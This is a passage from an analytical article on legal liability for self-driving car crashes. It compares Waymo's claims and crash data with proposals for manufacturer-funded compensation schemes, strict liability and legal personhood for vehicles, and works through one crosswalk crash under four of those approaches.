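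These results count against Marchant and Bazzi's fear that people would routinely claim against self-driving cars for crashes that others had caused, since Waymo would then have had many more claims. But the reductions are in the number of claims, not their size. With 92% fewer injury claims, Waymo's total injury bill would still exceed that of human drivers if its average claim cost more than 12.5 times as much (1 ÷ 0.08), and Smith's verdict data do not rule that out.

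Insurers have noticed the same gap in the evidence. In July 2026, the trade association NAMIC said insurers still needed credible data on repair costs and on the frequency, severity and causes of losses before they could price miles driven by automated systems differently from miles driven by people (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Uncertainty about liability therefore remained eight years after the Phoenix launch.

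A newer study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counts crashes instead of claims. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). An insurer could not safely use the Phoenix figure to set prices in Orlando, one of the cities Waymo is expanding into.

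Waymo's growth shows that a company can build a large driverless service under ordinary liability law, but not how much larger the service would be under a more lenient rule. Waymo also belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and can survive a verdict that would ruin a small firm. These figures would also omit any firms that liability deterred from starting.

Smith suggested a way to test the claim that liability is keeping a finished product off the market. A developer could show the public a system that is ready for sale and promise to release it if the law changes. This would at least help show whether the obstacle is legal or technical, although a developer hoping for more favorable law might bluff.

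Liability may also have affected what kind of business companies chose. Smith expected uncertainty to push them toward selling rides, because a taxi operator can change its fares as it learns what crashes cost. A company that sells a car has to guess at perhaps 15 years of claims when it makes the sale. The spread of self-driving taxis does not prove Smith right, because saving the driver's pay is reason enough to start with taxis. It also leaves open whether manufacturers would be as willing to sell self-driving cars to private owners, the buyers Gurney had in mind.

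## Proposals to replace lawsuits over defects

Gurney's position raises the question of who should pay for a crash in autonomous mode and the separate question of whether the victim must first prove that the car had a defect. Someone can agree that the manufacturer should pay but still think a lawsuit over software is a bad way to collect the money.

Abraham and Rabin take this view in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). In a footnote, they list "Sue My Car Not Me" among works that envision liability without a defect but do so "without substantial analysis or elaboration". They try to supply the missing detail and do not dispute Gurney's choice of payer.

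### Schemes in which the manufacturer still pays

Abraham and Rabin model their proposal on workers' compensation, which made employers pay for injuries at work without a lawsuit over who had been careless. They propose a form of enterprise liability, a rule that makes an industry pay for the injuries its activity causes, whether or not anyone shows a defect. It would cover any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a car that never needs a person to take over in the conditions it is built for. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could claim. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that covers the claims, and the car owner's insurer would process each claim for a commission.

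Their own summary, *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), proposes covering victims' medical expenses without limit and paying up to $1 million for lost wages. A victim could also receive up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries, and the heirs of someone killed could receive up to $1 million. In return, victims would lose the right to sue over a defect. State courts could still award punitive damages for egregious conduct, which was one of the threats that worried Marchant and Bazzi.

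Some disputes about fault would remain too. A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car might get nothing. The fund also would not pay if it could prove that the owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update, caused the injury. The victim would then presumably have to sue the owner.

Abraham and Rabin argue that the law would not need to settle trolley problems under their scheme. The manufacturer pays for the consequences whichever way it programs the car, so no court has to decide whether the choice was a defect. But the scheme's benefit limits could distort the manufacturer's programming choice. A death would cost the fund at most $1 million plus any medical bills, while a survivor with lifelong injuries could cost far more.

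The scheme would start only when 25% of registered vehicles were highly automated, which is roughly 65 million of the about 260 million cars registered in the United States. Until then, ordinary law would apply, with the difficulties of proof that troubled Gurney.

Logue's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* proposes enterprise liability for every car on public roads, including those that people drive themselves. Enterprise liability would replace products liability, negligence claims against drivers and existing no-fault insurance. Carmakers would pay even for crashes caused by drunk drivers, because Logue wants the price of each car to reflect the full cost of its crashes. Ordinary cars would become more expensive, which would give safer self-driving cars an advantage.

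Logue's rule would reverse the problem Marchant and Lindor identified. In the earlier example of the small state, the switch to self-driving cars raised manufacturers' yearly bill from $3 million to $30 million. Under Logue's rule, the switch would cut their bill from $100 million to $50 million. The weakness is that careful and reckless drivers would pay the same price for the same car. Logue hopes that manufacturers would work with insurers to adjust premiums and improve driving habits.

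Paolino proposes replacing state lawsuits over defective designs with a federal law that requires manufacturers to buy insurance for crashes involving their self-driving cars. A victim would have to show only that such a car caused their injury. The policy would cover medical and funeral costs, death benefits, property damage and reasonable legal fees, but pay little or nothing for emotional distress.

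Paolino cites the 1976 swine-flu vaccination program as a precedent. Congress shielded the vaccine's manufacturers and let injured people claim against the government instead. The government paid $90 million to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, without requiring them to show that the vaccine was defective. The comparison supports paying without proof of a defect but not charging the manufacturer, since the government paid these claims.

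Paolino would also let the law expire once a standard for judging the cars' software was established. It is unclear how that standard would develop if nobody could bring a design case in the meantime.

### Schemes that share or shift the cost

In *Compensation at the Crossroads*, Pearl proposes a compensation fund run by the federal road-safety agency. A tax on each highly automated car would finance it, with the cost divided between the manufacturer and the buyer. Pearl cites Gurney when arguing that the government has little reason to use public money for the fund.

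Victims would have to apply to the fund before suing, but they could refuse its offer and go to court. Anyone who accepted would give up claims against the car's manufacturer, designer and programmer, though not against other drivers. Manufacturers could opt out of the fund, in which case they would not pay the tax and would face ordinary lawsuits.

Pearl estimates that the fund would pay out about $2 billion a year, which works out at $270 per car if 7.4 million are sold annually. The calculation starts with 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year and assumes that automation prevents 94% of them. Pearl then counts 1,050 fatal crashes and 72,000 injuries, which is only 3% of the original numbers. A 94% reduction would leave 6%:

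- Fatal crashes: 35,000 × 0.06 = 2,100, at $1.4 million each, or $2.94 billion
- Injuries: 2.4 million × 0.06 = 144,000, at $7,000 each, or $1.01 billion

The total is about $3.95 billion, or $530 per car. That may be too low, because Pearl applies the average cost of a mild or moderate injury, $7,000, to every injury. The tax would still add little to the price of a new car. Pearl stresses that the estimate is very rough.

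Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, would keep these cases in court and change the rule for only a few of them. Ordinary products liability would continue to apply when someone could trace a crash to a defect, or reasonably infer one. If nobody could explain the crash, courts would impose strict liability, regardless of fault. The carmaker and the companies that supplied its sensors and software would be liable together, and the victim could collect the whole award from any of them.

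Vladeck thinks it unfair to leave the loss with a blameless victim when the companies can spread it through their prices. He also expects that arguing about complex software would often cost more than paying the claim, and that a predictable rule would encourage innovation. He makes this proposal without discussing Gurney.

Abraham and Rabin describe Vladeck's rule as covering every injury from highly automated cars, but Vladeck limits it to a "select group of cases". Because of that limit, a victim with weak evidence of a defect could end up worse off than one with no evidence, and the parties might spend a lot of money arguing over whether the crash was inexplicable. Abraham and Rabin also see no need to make suppliers liable to victims, because a carmaker can recover its costs from its suppliers by contract.

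Vladeck also briefly considers treating the car as a legal person that must carry its own insurance. Sellwood (2017) develops this idea in *The Road to Autonomy* by comparing the car to a corporation. The victim would sue the car, and its owner would be protected like a shareholder. The money would come from a reserve fund that both the owner and the manufacturer pay into. Sellwood points out that the law already treats some nonhuman things as legal persons, such as New Zealand's Whanganui River.

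This proposal changes who pays but keeps much of the dispute over fault. The fund's administrator would use the car's data recorder to determine whether the car was to blame, so a victim could still lose if the data showed no error. It is also unclear what legal personality adds, since the car has no money apart from the fund, and a fund can pay victims without anyone having to sue a car.

### One crash under four approaches

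Suppose a driverless car hits a woman in a crosswalk while its passenger is reading. She has $100,000 in medical bills and loses $50,000 in wages, but eventually recovers fully. A jury would value her pain and suffering at $200,000. Engineers examine the car and cannot find a defect or explain why it failed to stop. All the numbers are invented, and the table assumes that each scheme is already in force.

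| Approach | What she must show | Who pays | What she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurney | Possibly a defect | Manufacturer | $350,000, or nothing if she needs a defect and cannot prove one |
| Abraham and Rabin | An injury from the car's operation | Fund paid for by manufacturers | $150,000 |
| Pearl | An injury caused by the car | Fund paid for by manufacturers and buyers | $150,000, plus any allowance for pain and suffering |
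| Vladeck | A crash that nobody can explain | Carmaker and its suppliers | $350,000, less legal costs |

Under Gurney's scheme, the passenger owes nothing, because someone reading a book could not have prevented the crash. The injured person's remaining claim is against the manufacturer, and its success depends on whether Gurney's presumption replaces proof of a defect or only identifies the right defendant. If she still has to prove a defect, her best chance is that a court will infer one from the car's failure to stop.

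Abraham and Rabin would pay her bills and lost wages but nothing for pain and suffering, because she has no permanent or long-term injury. Pearl lets the fund's administrators decide whether to pay for pain and suffering, and notes that the federal vaccine fund caps such payments at $250,000. If she thought Pearl's fund had offered too little, she could sue, but would face the same problem of proof as before.

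Whether $150,000 is a bad deal depends on her chances in court. If a lawyer took a third of a $350,000 award, she would keep about $233,000. In Smith's verdict data, plaintiffs won 47% of motor-vehicle injury cases brought as product claims. At those odds, her lawsuit would be worth about $110,000 on average, before she paid any experts. Her case would probably be weaker than average, since nobody can find a defect. But someone with a serious injury and strong evidence could lose a lot by giving up the right to sue.

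### The record of no-fault insurance

Trial lawyers are the most determined opponents of these funds. *Driven to Safety* (2017), a report by their national association, the American Association for Justice, argues that states have already tried no-fault compensation, which pays crash victims without proof of negligence or a product defect, and found it flawed. Massachusetts adopted no-fault car insurance in 1971, and many states followed. The association cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that premiums rose faster in no-fault states over 20 years and ended up 50% higher than elsewhere. Premiums fell by 10% to 30% in states that went back to lawsuits. The association's members earn their living from lawsuits, but that does not affect RAND's figures.

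Abraham and Rabin reply that the old schemes were very different from theirs because those schemes dealt with crashes for which drivers were responsible. This is a fair answer to one of the association's complaints, that no-fault protected bad drivers, but it is less convincing about costs. Sellwood, who also rejects ordinary no-fault insurance for driverless cars, attributes the higher premiums largely to medical bills. Car insurers in no-fault states paid bills that health insurers would have covered elsewhere, and paid a larger share of what doctors charged.

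The fund that Abraham and Rabin propose could have the same problem, since it would pay medical bills without limit and before health insurance did. They suggest that patients might pay a larger share when they use doctors outside an approved network. Still, some of the extra cost in no-fault states just shifted from one insurer to another, so the rise in car premiums overstates what the system cost the public.

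The trial lawyers attack no-fault, but they partly agree with Gurney. They think strict liability may eventually be the best rule for driverless cars, under which the victim would have to prove only that the injury happened and that the defendant was responsible. They would accept making the manufacturer pay, but they want a court to decide the award.

### Whether manufacturers would still improve their cars

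A fund can also weaken the incentive to build safer cars if every company pays at the same rate. Suppose a company makes 10% of the self-driving cars on the road, and a flaw in its software causes $20 million in extra claims. If the fund charges companies by market share, the company pays only $2 million and its competitors pay the rest. If the fund charges each company for the claims its own cars cause, the company pays the full $20 million.

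Abraham and Rabin would base each company's payments on market share at first, then on its claims record once there was enough data. Paolino would adjust premiums similarly, so that a company with 25% of the cars but consistently 20% of the accidents would pay 20% of the fund. Both plans would work better for large companies than for new ones, whose cars may have too few crashes for a reliable record.

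Abraham and Rabin argue that their rule could give manufacturers a stronger incentive to improve safety than defect law does, because they would also pay for crashes that nobody yet knows how to prevent. In their example, two cars normally communicate to avoid each other, but one car's system fails and they collide. The maker of the other car would still pay for injuries to that car's passengers. It would therefore have a reason to find ways of coping with such failures, even though a court would probably find no defect in its car.

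Pearl's tax would be harder to defend on this point because it does not depend on a company's safety record. Pearl relies on regulation instead. To get the fund's protection, manufacturers would have to share safety data with the federal agency and make the improvements it required, such as fixing a security hole by a certain date. This could work well if the agency understood the software, but Pearl acknowledges that the agency has struggled to keep up with the technology.

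### The case for limited immunity

*When the Trial Lawyers Come for the Robot Cars*, a commentary from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, puts more weight on the danger that lawsuits could delay safer cars. It cites a forecast that self-driving cars would save almost 22,000 American lives a year if 90% of vehicles used the technology. It argues that American law encourages weak claims because the loser does not usually pay the winner's legal fees. It suggests that if litigation became excessive, Congress could give manufacturers some immunity and compensate victims from a fund.

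The model for replacing these lawsuits is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which Congress passed after lawsuits threatened to cause vaccine shortages. The act limited manufacturers' liability and created a fund for harmed children, paid for by a small tax on vaccines. But the commentary recommends letting the courts handle driverless cars first, since the lawsuits might not matter. Waymo's expansion under ordinary liability law suggests that Congress has no reason to step in yet.

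The American Association for Justice objects that immunity removes the pressure to improve a product. It cites a vaccine that had not been updated for more than half a century and had an unusually high number of adverse events. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the 1986 act barred claims over the vaccine's design. The association also reports that the vaccine fund compensates fewer than one in three claimants. That figure is a weaker argument against a fund for car crashes, because it is usually much easier to tell whether a car hit someone than whether a vaccine caused an illness.

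### Liability for AI in general

Vladeck treats self-driving cars as an early example of machines that make decisions their designers did not anticipate, and he extends his argument to others, such as autonomous drones. If nobody can trace such a decision to a human mistake, a drone's victim faces the same difficulty as the woman on the crosswalk.

The proposal to give cars legal personality had a broader counterpart in Europe. Sellwood describes a draft report that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee approved by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The report proposed treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons". Their producers or owners would have to buy insurance, and a fund would cover damage that the insurance did not.

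A legislature could instead make the company that developed the system pay for crashes, much as Gurney would make the carmaker pay. Victims would still have to explain what went wrong inside the software unless the law also dropped the requirement to prove a defect.
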